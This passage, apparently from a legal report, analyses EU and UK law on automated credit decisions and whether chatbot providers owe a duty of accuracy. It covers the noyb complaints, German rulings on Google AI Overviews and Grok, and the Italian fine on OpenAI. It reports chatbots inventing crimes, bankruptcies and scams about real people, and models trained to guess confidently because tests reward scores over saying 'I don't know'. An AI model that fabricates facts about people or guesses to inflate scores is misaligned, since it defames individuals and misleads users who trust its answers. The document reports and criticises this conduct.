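A lender could provide all four safeguards and still use a poor formula. In its separate guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO therefore distinguishes the accuracy principle from statistical accuracy. It applies the accuracy principle to a system's outputs as well as its inputs, but does not require every prediction to come true. Statistical accuracy matters mainly because of the fairness principle, since a company treats people unfairly if it judges them with a system that is not accurate enough for the purpose.

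The share of correct answers is a poor measure of this. The ICO gives the example of an inbox in which 90 per cent of the emails are spam. A filter that labelled everything as spam would be 90 per cent accurate but useless. The lender's formula has a similar problem. In the earlier example, among past borrowers with clean records, 60 of every 1,000 recent movers defaulted, compared with 40 of every 1,000 others. With 1,000 borrowers in each group, the two policies compare as follows.

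| | Refuse recent movers, as the formula does | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 2,000 | 1,020 (51%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Defaults avoided, out of 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Reliable borrowers refused, out of 1,900 | 940 | 0 |

Approving every applicant would be right far more often than the lender's decisions, but it would avoid no defaults. The lender turns away almost 16 reliable borrowers for each default it avoids. The ICO wants companies to examine different kinds of error separately, but its guidance does not say whether that is too many. It would require the lender to know this ratio, which is useful to a regulator but much less useful to an applicant who never sees the test.

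The ICO also advises companies to make clear in their records which information is inferred. The lender's file should show that 524 is a statistical estimate, where the data came from and which system produced it. If the lender later finds that the system was flawed, it should record that too. A clear label could stop another company from mistaking the estimate for a fact about her, but it won't change the lender's automated decision to refuse her at 524.

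### When a label is not enough

*Aven v Orbis*, which the High Court in London decided in July 2020, shows that a company cannot always avoid responsibility for a claim by attributing it to someone else. Orbis is the private intelligence firm of Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In September 2016, while investigating Donald Trump's links with Russia for an American client, Steele wrote a memorandum about three businessmen behind Russia's Alfa Group. According to the memorandum, two of them, Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, had used an employee in the 1990s to deliver large amounts of illicit cash to Vladimir Putin, then deputy mayor of St Petersburg.

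The three men sued under the Data Protection Act 1998, which was then in force. The Act protected an organisation that had accurately recorded what somebody else told it, but only if the organisation had taken reasonable steps to ensure the information was accurate. Mr Justice Warby held that the allegation about the cash was inaccurate and that Orbis had not done enough to check it. Such a serious accusation needed closer attention, more questions and more vigorous checking. He awarded Aven and Fridman £18,000 each but rejected other parts of the claim.

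On this reasoning, the more a missed payment matters to the decision, the more carefully a lender should check it, even if its records correctly name the credit bureau as the source. The case is less helpful to the applicant who moved house, because the judge had to decide whether something had happened in the 1990s, while the applicant disputes a forecast. The duty to take reasonable steps might still help her if the lender had never tested its formula, because the lender could then hardly claim to have taken such steps.

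### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity. The Council gave final approval to a companion law on AI in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving from the whole package, not from automated decisions alone, at €5 billion by 2029.

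Article 22 now begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission proposed starting with a permission instead, in wording that appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). A company could make such a decision "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied, and the Commission did not change the paragraph on human intervention and contesting decisions. Its proposal was therefore much more cautious than the British Act.

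The main change was to the contract exception. Under regulators' existing guidelines, automation is not necessary if the company could achieve its aim by another effective and less intrusive method. A lender with 300 applicants a year and a two-term formula could easily have an employee decide, so it would struggle to meet that test. Under the Commission's wording, it would no longer matter that a person could make the decision. Under the accompanying recital, companies would have been expected to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but not to compare those methods with human decision-making.

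AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, criticises the Commission for wanting to abandon a general ban. The new wording no longer reads as a general ban, but automated decisions outside the three exceptions would have remained unlawful. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the civil-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects more precisely that companies could have justified automated decisions more easily whenever a contract was involved. This would include decisions about loans, insurance and phone subscriptions, which are among those people most often want to contest.

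The Commission defended allowing automated decisions with safeguards on the grounds of legal certainty. A bank with millions of customers cannot easily tell when a court would expect it to have employees make the decisions, and a customer who was refused could still ask for a human review. But a company could also have automated its decisions just because doing so was cheaper, without showing that its system worked well.

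### What the member states did with it

The Council's Cypriot presidency deleted the amendment to Article 22 and its recital from the draft of 20 February 2026, as EDRi's analysis confirms. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the GDPR changes still under discussion, and none concerned Article 22. The position that the member states agreed on 21 October therefore probably leaves the article unchanged.

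Supporters of reform were disappointed with the Council's work. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the drafts gave more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, says the package moved in entirely the wrong direction. The presidency replied in June that simplification should not change the GDPR's core principles, and noted that the Commission had supplied no impact assessment. Without one, it is hard to tell how much companies would have saved from the change to Article 22, or how many more people automated systems would have refused.

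The Council kept another Commission idea that could matter more to the two applicants. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if a person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That could make it harder for someone to get her file to sue over a loan. In 2023 the Court of Justice allowed a patient to obtain dental records even if the aim was to prepare a malpractice claim. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, Turki (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

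The presidency's February draft would instead require the company to demonstrate an "abusive intention". Its examples include a person who makes a request hoping it will be refused so that they can claim compensation, and one who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Companies can fairly complain about such requests. EDRi accepts that this version is more precise but would prefer no change. If the clause stays, EDRi wants it to say that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive in itself. EDRi also cites a joint opinion of the EU's data-protection authorities to support requiring clear evidence, written reasons and review by a regulator.

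That point matters to the applicant with the false entry because she cannot ask about a missed payment she has never heard of. She has to ask for everything, and under the Commission's recital, "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" would have counted as excessive. In June, some governments still wanted companies to need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was abusive. The presidency warned that this would affect people's rights and did not match recent case law, but left the wording in brackets for governments to discuss.

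The Council's argument about trade secrets, by contrast, concerned Article 4(8) of the Data Act, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. That is a separate law on access to data, such as data from connected products, and has little to do with credit scores. The June draft strengthened the protection of trade secrets in that article, but it did not change the rule from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a regulator or court must weigh secrecy against a person's right to an explanation.

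noyb's main objection to the October position is about AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) says that a new Article 88bis would generally let companies use personal data in the context of AI without consent, and calls this "digital expropriation". The presidency had deleted an earlier version by June, arguing that its safeguards largely repeated existing duties, but the member states brought the article back. Rudl describes it more mildly, as leaving the ordinary legal basis and the right to object in place. Even on noyb's reading, the article would only settle whether a company may use the data. A lender with an AI model would still have to comply with Article 22 before letting the model refuse anyone.

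Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl, who expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. Its members have many proposed amendments to consider, including the more than 1,000 on data protection and cookies that noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft by two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. The Commission's version of Article 22 could still return in the negotiations, but neither the Council nor Parliament seems eager to revive it.

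### The same refusal in London and Vienna

Suppose the lender has offices in both cities and uses the same formula in each.

| | London | Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Can the computer refuse her alone? | Yes, if the lender provides the four safeguards | Only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or she explicitly consents |
| Must the lender explain the refusal if she does not ask? | Yes | It must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result, but she has to ask for the full explanation |
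| If a credit bureau produced the score, does *SCHUFA* make the bureau a decision-maker? | A court may consider the ruling but need not follow it | Yes, if the lender draws strongly on the score |

The applicant with the false entry may do better in London, where the refusal should come with an explanation that mentions the missed payment. In Vienna she can get at least as much detail, but she has to ask for it. Once she knows about the entry, she can have it corrected in either city.

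In Vienna, the applicant who moved house can argue that the lender did not need to automate the decision, since an employee could have considered her file. If she is right, the refusal was unlawful even though 524 was the correct score. She lacks that argument in London, where she would have to show that the formula was unfair or that the lender had neglected a safeguard. The lender's failure to consider her income could create legal problems for it in both places, because British financial rules also require it to assess whether she can afford the loan.

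Winning in Vienna might not get her the loan. The lender could give an employee real authority over refusals, so that Article 22 no longer applied, and that employee might also distrust people who have just moved. She could still demand an explanation and a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, but only if the employee had used the computer's assessment.

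## Do chatbot providers owe a duty of accuracy?

The neighbour typed the applicant's name into a chatbot and read that a court had once declared her bankrupt. The neighbour made no decision about her, so she has no refusal to contest and no automated decision to have explained. If anyone owes her accuracy, it is the company that provides the chatbot. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that European law has no general duty to tell the truth, and they want lawmakers to create one for chatbot providers. The privacy organisation noyb argues that the GDPR's accuracy principle already binds these companies. The companies answer that a chatbot generates probable text, that they warn users about mistakes, and that the feasible fix is to block a false answer or have the chatbot search the web before answering.

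### Careless speech

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, predicts which words are likely to come next. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call such models "incidental truth tellers". A model tends to get a fact right if the correct statement appears often in its training data, but nobody consistently checks those data for truth. Companies then adjust the model using ratings from people, who may find an assertive answer more believable than a hesitant one.

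Careless speech is text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take to be true, and that has at least one of several defects. It may contain false or invented facts, cite invented references, or misreport what a source contains. An answer can also be careless even if every sentence in it is true, because it may leave out vital context, lack references, give no sign of uncertainty where it should, or follow one school of thought on a question with a well-established debate.

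When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a biography of one of them in the style of a pirate, it gave the wrong birthplace. Microsoft's Bing explained why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, though he never was, and linked to a newspaper article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. In a footnoted example closer to the applicant's problems, ChatGPT said a company must have explicit consent to process personal data under the GDPR. Consent is only one of six possible legal grounds, so an applicant who trusted that answer might accuse her lender of a breach it had not committed. She probably wouldn't notice the mistake, though a data-protection lawyer would. Wachter and colleagues worry more about errors like this than about wild fabrications, which people can spot.

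Careless speech differs from lies and disinformation because it requires no intent to deceive. It is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", the talk of someone who wants to persuade and does not care what is true. Wachter and colleagues think this label does not quite fit either, because companies train their models partly for truthfulness. Careless speech also differs from defamation, because it need not be about anyone or damage anyone's reputation.

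The harm from inaccurate generated text builds up slowly as people publish it, others copy the errors, and companies train new models on the result. Wachter and colleagues compare this with the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by replacing English words one at a time. Few people read those pages closely, so the mistakes survived and gave readers a false idea of the language.

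The false bankruptcy fits the definition of careless speech because it is an invented fact stated confidently. But Wachter and colleagues leave damage to one person's reputation or finances to existing law. They designed the duty they propose mainly to protect public knowledge, not someone in the applicant's position.

### Few duties to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues looked for a duty of truth in European human-rights law and found only fragments of one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mostly binds public bodies, and its guarantee of free expression also protects incorrect statements. The European Court of Human Rights has held that people have no right to be spared false content, and it does not arbitrate historical fact.

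Existing duties apply to particular kinds of work. Advertisers may not mislead consumers, journalists must act in good faith to provide reliable information, and archives must keep accurate records. An advertiser who uses a chatbot to write copy must still check it, but the chatbot's provider does not take on the advertiser's duty. Wachter and colleagues think lawmakers could fairly easily extend such duties to a chatbot built for one job, such as sorting patients by urgency. For a general-purpose chatbot, they consider archives and libraries the best model, because people increasingly use chatbots to look things up.

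The AI Act does not impose a general duty of accuracy on chatbot providers. It has accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, but a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk by default. A provider must document its model and tell users they are dealing with a machine, but users can't tell from this whether an answer is true. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Wachter and colleagues thought disinformation might count as such a risk but doubted that careless speech would.

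In 2024 they also thought it unlikely that the Digital Services Act applied to companies like OpenAI, because the Act covers services that carry or host other people's content, and a chatbot produces its own. This view is now partly out of date. OpenAI reports under the Act (*2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*), and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) describes a further step in August 2026. The Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks and undergo outside audits. The risks it lists include illegal content and harm to public health, but a subtle mistake about consent under the GDPR does not fit either category.

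Two liability directives were still under negotiation when Wachter and colleagues wrote. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over AI by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. Wachter and colleagues expected little from it, because a claimant would first have to show that the provider had breached a duty, and providers had no duty of truth. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally withdrew it that October.

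The revised Product Liability Directive is now law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software as a product, so a company can be liable for a defect without being at fault. But it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It does not cover financial loss alone or invasion of privacy. If the applicant lost a loan because someone at the bank believed the chatbot, she could not recover the extra interest under it. Someone made ill by a false accusation might have a claim, but the directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so the provider could argue that a false sentence is not a defect in its software.

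### "Fraud" and "Scientology"

Wachter and colleagues found the most promising basis for a duty in a German case about Google's search suggestions. In 2011 the chairman of a food-supplement company sued Google because typing his name into the search box produced the suggestions "fraud" and "Scientology", neither of which had any basis in fact. Two courts in Cologne ruled against him, but in May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions infringed his personality rights, which protect a person's reputation among other things.

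The judges knew the suggestions came largely from other people's searches, but they still held Google responsible, for two reasons. First, Google designs its search to be useful, so a user expects a suggested word to have some real connection with the name. Second, Google's own program had analysed the searches and combined the words, so the suggestions were Google's content and not a third party's.

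Both reasons apply at least as well to a chatbot, because its provider designs it to be helpful and no third party writes its answers. The claim that a court declared the applicant bankrupt is also much more explicit than her name followed by the word "bankruptcy". A provider that says its model only calculates probabilities is therefore using a defence that the German judges have already rejected for a simpler system.

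But the court did not require Google to check its suggestions in advance. Google had to act once the person affected reported an infringement, and then had to prevent similar ones. In 2014, after the case went back to Cologne, the appeal court there ordered Google to stop suggesting "Scientology" but awarded no damages. The chairman's success also depended on harm to his reputation, and Wachter and colleagues admit that much careless speech would not meet that condition.

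The applicant could use this reasoning to make the provider stop repeating the false statement about bankruptcy, but it wouldn't help anyone challenge the wrong answer about consent, which defames no one. The ruling is good authority for a duty to respond to complaints but much weaker authority for a general duty of truth, most of which lawmakers would have to create.

### A duty to minimise careless speech

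The proposed duty would apply to providers of general-purpose and specialised language models, and to commercial products built on them. Providers would have to align their models with a variety of reliable sources instead of favouring the most common statement, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they did this. They would consult local groups on contentious topics, and the public would have a say in the training and restrictions that shape a model's answers. Wachter and colleagues mention indicators of uncertainty as one way to comply. They do not set an acceptable error rate, name an authority to enforce the duty or specify a penalty.

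One objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues answer that no single body, public or private, should do so. Their duty concerns procedure, meaning how a provider chooses sources, justifies claims and shows doubt. This works well for the question about consent, where a provider can test its model against the text of the GDPR. It works less well where accuracy conflicts with variety, such as when many people hold a view that the evidence contradicts. The definition calls for several viewpoints mainly where a debate is well established, so somebody still has to decide which debates qualify. Wachter and Mittelstadt's earlier proposal on inferences had a similar gap, since it did not say who would judge what is acceptable.

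A duty of truth could also restrict what people can read. If a company risked a penalty for each false sentence, it might make its chatbot refuse to discuss anything disputed. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that existing restrictions can stop models from discussing violence against minorities, which helps erase it from history. A duty about design and reporting would create less pressure to refuse than liability for individual sentences. But it would still give public institutions influence over answers that many people read, and public participation is a poor safeguard where the government controls the participants.

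Any strict version of the duty would be very hard to meet if, as Wachter and colleagues believe, language models inevitably produce careless speech. They therefore ask providers to minimise it, much as the GDPR demands "every reasonable step". Research from OpenAI suggests that providers can do a good deal to reduce it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, explains that birthdays are difficult because they follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has rarely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

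A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, but most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess. Alongside that paper, OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The results below are scaled to 1,000 questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
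| Correct answers | 240 | 220 |
| Wrong answers | 750 | 260 |
| No answer | 10 | 520 |

The newer model gave 20 fewer correct answers and 490 fewer wrong ones, but it left more than half of the questions unanswered. This supports Wachter and colleagues' view that error rates depend partly on what developers choose to reward, which a law could influence.

### A birthday and a murder that never happened

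noyb does not ask for a new law. On 29 April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data-protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. He was Max Schrems, noyb's founder, as he confirmed to the magazine in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). The Polish cybersecurity researcher Lukasz Olejnik had complained about OpenAI in his own country the year before.

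Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not given Schrems proper access to his data, so he could not find out what it held about him or where the wrong date came from.

The other complaint concerned a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure and has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and attempting to murder the third, that he had been sentenced to 21 years, and that the case had shocked the country. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen was most afraid that somebody might read and believe it.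 He wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

noyb (2025) filed his complaint with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it would produce accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

noyb's complaint argues in just three paragraphs that the output was false personal data, that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to ensure accuracy, and that OpenAI therefore broke Article 5(1)(d). But a false output does not prove that the company neglected a reasonable step, and the complaint does not identify one that OpenAI should have taken before Holmen typed his question. noyb could strengthen its case by pointing out that OpenAI later gave ChatGPT the ability to search the web when someone asks about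 a person, and the murder story stopped appearing. If that step was already practical when Holmen asked, a regulator could find that OpenAI should have taken it sooner.

*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, October 2026) addresses the prior question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. It concludes that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If Holmen had asked for a ghost story with himself as the villain, a murder in it would not have been a claim about him. But he asked a factual question and received what looked like a news summary, so his case is among the clearest. The bankruptcy is similar, because the neighbour had no reason to think it was fiction.

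noyb's reading would help people like Holmen and the applicant without any new legislation. But because the accuracy principle covers only personal data, it reaches much less careless speech than the proposed duty.

| What the chatbot's answer contains | Accuracy principle | Revised Product Liability Directive | Proposed duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim that a court declared the applicant bankrupt | Covered, on noyb's reading | Not covered unless it causes a listed harm, such as a recognised psychological illness | Covered |
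| A false claim that the GDPR always requires explicit consent | Not covered, because it is not about a person | Very unlikely to be covered | Covered |
| A true but one-sided account of an established debate in philosophy | Not covered | Very unlikely to be covered | Covered |

### Is a warning enough?

In terms that noyb quotes in Holmen's complaint, OpenAI attributes errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". noyb treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. A provider could use the same fact as a defence. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, as the Court of Justice repeated in *Deldits*, and the provider might describe its purpose as generating plausible text instead of keeping a register of facts.

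The ICO accepts part of this argument. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, it said that how accurate a model's outputs must be depends on the model's purpose. A company that uses a model to summarise customers' complaints needs accurate statements, while a game designer who wants story ideas does not. This is sensible for a tool with one use, but a general-purpose chatbot writes both stories and biographies, so its provider would need to meet the stricter standard at least when someone asks a factual question about a real person.

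The EU's regulators were less receptive. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. In a May 2024 report, the taskforce acknowledged that OpenAI processes data to train its model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it said OpenAI must still comply with the accuracy principle, because users are likely to take the answers as fact, including answers about people. This is close to the German judges' reasoning about autocomplete. The report gave only preliminary views and did not find that OpenAI had broken the law.

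The taskforce also wanted providers to tell users clearly that the text may be biased or made up, but it did not think a warning was enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. In the applicant's case, for example, a warning may make the neighbour more careful, but the applicant never sees it, and the false sentence about her remains on the neighbour's screen. Companies also undercut their warnings by advertising how useful the answers are. Wachter and colleagues found that Google invited users of its Gemini chatbot to check answers with a special button, then warned them that this feature could make mistakes too.

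### Blocking, searching or retraining

If a warning isn't enough, the provider has to change what the chatbot produces. It can block answers, but this often removes more than the error. In its 2024 complaint, noyb reported that OpenAI said it could not block Schrems's wrong birthday without also blocking other information about him. That autumn, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to print certain names. One was the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier produced a false claim that he had been sentenced to prison for bribery. Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it, including the customer whose missed payment ended up on the applicant's file.

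Searching the web is a better remedy where reliable pages exist. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 4.8 per cent of answers from the model's reasoning version contained a major factual error with search switched on, compared with 22 per cent for its predecessor, o3. But a chatbot that searches may still find a poor source or misreport a good one. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four leading assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are better evidence of what search can fix than of current error rates.

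Neither fix satisfies noyb, which argues that the GDPR applies to data inside the system as well as to the answers users see. ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but on this view that alone does not make OpenAI compliant. noyb thinks the false data may still be in the model and that nobody can be sure of removing them without retraining the whole model.

Hamburg's data-protection authority takes almost the opposite view. In a July 2024 discussion paper, it argued that a language model contains no personal data. During training, a program splits text into fragments, often shorter than a word, and the model stores numerical relationships between them instead of records about people. If this is right, Holmen cannot demand correction of the model, but he can still exercise his rights over the output of a chatbot built on it. Blocking the false answer or using search to replace it would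 then be a complete remedy, if it worked reliably.

The European Data Protection Board decided in its December 2024 opinion that authorities must examine each model individually, so it adopted neither position. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract those data from it, deliberately or by accident. Hamburg's general rule is hard to maintain under this test, because researchers have extracted names and contact details from some models.

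But it does not prove noyb right about Holmen. As Jansen's article explains, a hallucination is new text, not a copy of an error in the training data, so OpenAI may never have had a stored sentence about a murder in Trondheim to erase. Holmen needs the chatbot to stop generating the story, however someone words the question, and a regulator could order that without deciding what the model contains.

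### A fine in Italy and two files in Dublin

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted first and went furthest. In March 2023 it temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data, partly because its answers were not always accurate. OpenAI restored the service a month later after making several changes. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct inaccurate statements, and offered people a way to have them erased instead.

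In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) describes violations that include training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform users properly. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not notified it of a data breach in March 2023. These grounds concern how OpenAI trained and ran its service, not whether ChatGPT's answers were true, although people sometimes cite the fine as a precedent on false answers.

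The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the whole order a year later (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the order as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point, jurisdiction. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis appears in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), stress that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

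OpenAI has opened an office in Dublin, and if that office is its main establishment in the EU, the Irish regulator takes the lead. noyb argued that Holmen's case should stay in Norway because the Dublin office, where it had counted 22 employees on LinkedIn, mainly handles sales, and people in San Francisco make the decisions about the model. It also pointed out that the Garante had started another investigation of OpenAI in 2024 without deferring to Ireland. The Rome judgment has made that example much less useful.

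Both of noyb's complaints are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority first tried to settle Schrems's case. In June 2024 OpenAI sent him a reply to his access request that noyb considered incomplete. That September the authority concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025, and the log showed no further step by December 2025.

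Holmen's complaint reached the Irish regulator faster but has not got much further. The regulator had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025, when it sent an update. That update is the latest entry in noyb's log, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after Holmen made it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for its December 2024 opinion on whether AI models contain personal data, and it has advised companies on their AI products for years. The regulator's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) collects lessons from that work. Its observations on AI technologies have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. Neither Schrems nor Holmen has received a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the accuracy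 principle.

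## Who is liable when a machine makes a false statement?

On 28 August 2026, a colleague told a German doctor what a Google search for his name was returning. Anyone who searched for his name with the word *Freistellung* (suspension from a post) got a detailed answer from Google's AI Mode, which writes its own text. It said he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day and learned that it would take no action. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the Aachen Regional Court then prohibited the false answers in urgent proceedings.

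The doctor obtained his order within seven weeks, while Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who complained to data-protection regulators about a murder story ChatGPT invented about him, has waited more than 20 months for a decision. The doctor relied on the general German law protecting a person's reputation, which is much older than chatbots. If this kind of law already holds companies liable for what their machines write, there is less need for the new duty of truth that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose.

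### Whose statement is it?

The operator of an ordinary search engine is rarely liable for the pages it lists. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that nobody can reasonably expect the operator to check them all, so it has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich Regional Court considered Google's argument that the same rule should apply to its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026).

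In January 2026 somebody entered the name of a Munich publisher into Google and accepted the search box's suggestion to add *Betrugsmasche*, or scam. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, and advised readers what to do. Google's software had confused the publisher with unrelated businesses. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about those businesses, didn't mention the publisher.

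The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later a search still produced similar text.

The claimants were companies, so they could not use the GDPR, and the court found that the AI Act would at most have let them complain to an authority. The court therefore applied the German Civil Code, which lets a person demand that someone stop infringing their personality rights. Companies have a version of these rights that protects their standing in business.

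The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. Unlike a list of links, which shows what other people have written, the overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings. Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google controls the AI and its algorithms, and Google could at least have compared the overview with its source pages. Search engines enjoy special protection because people need them to find things on the web, and the court saw no such need for AI Overviews.

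The judges also considered how Google's argument would affect the publishers. The publishers could not sue the linked sites, which contained nothing about them, and could act against Google only if the error was obvious at first sight, so nobody would be responsible for any other false claim.

The court prohibited Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is an interim injunction, which a court grants without a full trial, on evidence that makes the legal claim credible. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google said in June it planned to appeal. Google's spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general.

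*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Other German courts had already come close to that theory, however. In 2024 the Kiel Regional Court held the operator of a business-information website directly responsible after the site's software wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator blamed an automated process, but the court reasoned that the operator had chosen to use that process to answer users' queries.

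LG Hamburg (2025) concerned Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that posts on the social network X from its own account. In August 2025, Grok replied to a user with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state money, including the campaign group Campact. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence that it did. The court prohibited the statement without an oral hearing. It held that xAI was responsible for the statement as operator of the account, and had in any case adopted it as its own by presenting it there.

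Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a very different view of the same Google feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. The court rejected the claim. It regarded the overview as a new format for search results and thought a reasonably attentive user would understand that the AI was only summarising other people's pages. It also found that Google did not steer the content, which depended on what others had published.

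The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. The perfume company sued under trade mark law, which covers only a company's use of a brand in its own commercial communication, and nobody alleged that the overviews contained false claims. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings are compatible, since the Munich overview went well beyond its sources and the Berlin texts largely kept to theirs.

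This explanation works for the invented connection with dubious businesses, but less well for some of the other claims in the Munich case. Google argued that customers had complained online about unjustified payment reminders and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The Munich court held that even if the overview drew on such reviews, Google had adopted the claims by putting them in its own words. Under the Berlin court's reasoning, a summary of a customer's review would still be the customer's content. A higher court will probably have to decide which view applies when an AI faithfully summarises a false source.

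English law has a precedent closer to the Berlin view. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a distance-learning company sued Google because a search for the company's name returned a snippet containing the word "scam". The High Court held that Google was not the publisher of the snippet, because its software had extracted the words from a web forum without human involvement. A chatbot's provider could also argue that no human was involved, but it could not point to a forum where somebody had written the words.

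In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and the news site BNN Breaking in the High Court in 2024. Microsoft's MSN portal had shown his photograph with a report about a different broadcaster, who was on trial for sexual misconduct. BNN used AI to rewrite other outlets' articles, so the case concerns both a company that generates machine-written text and one that distributes it.

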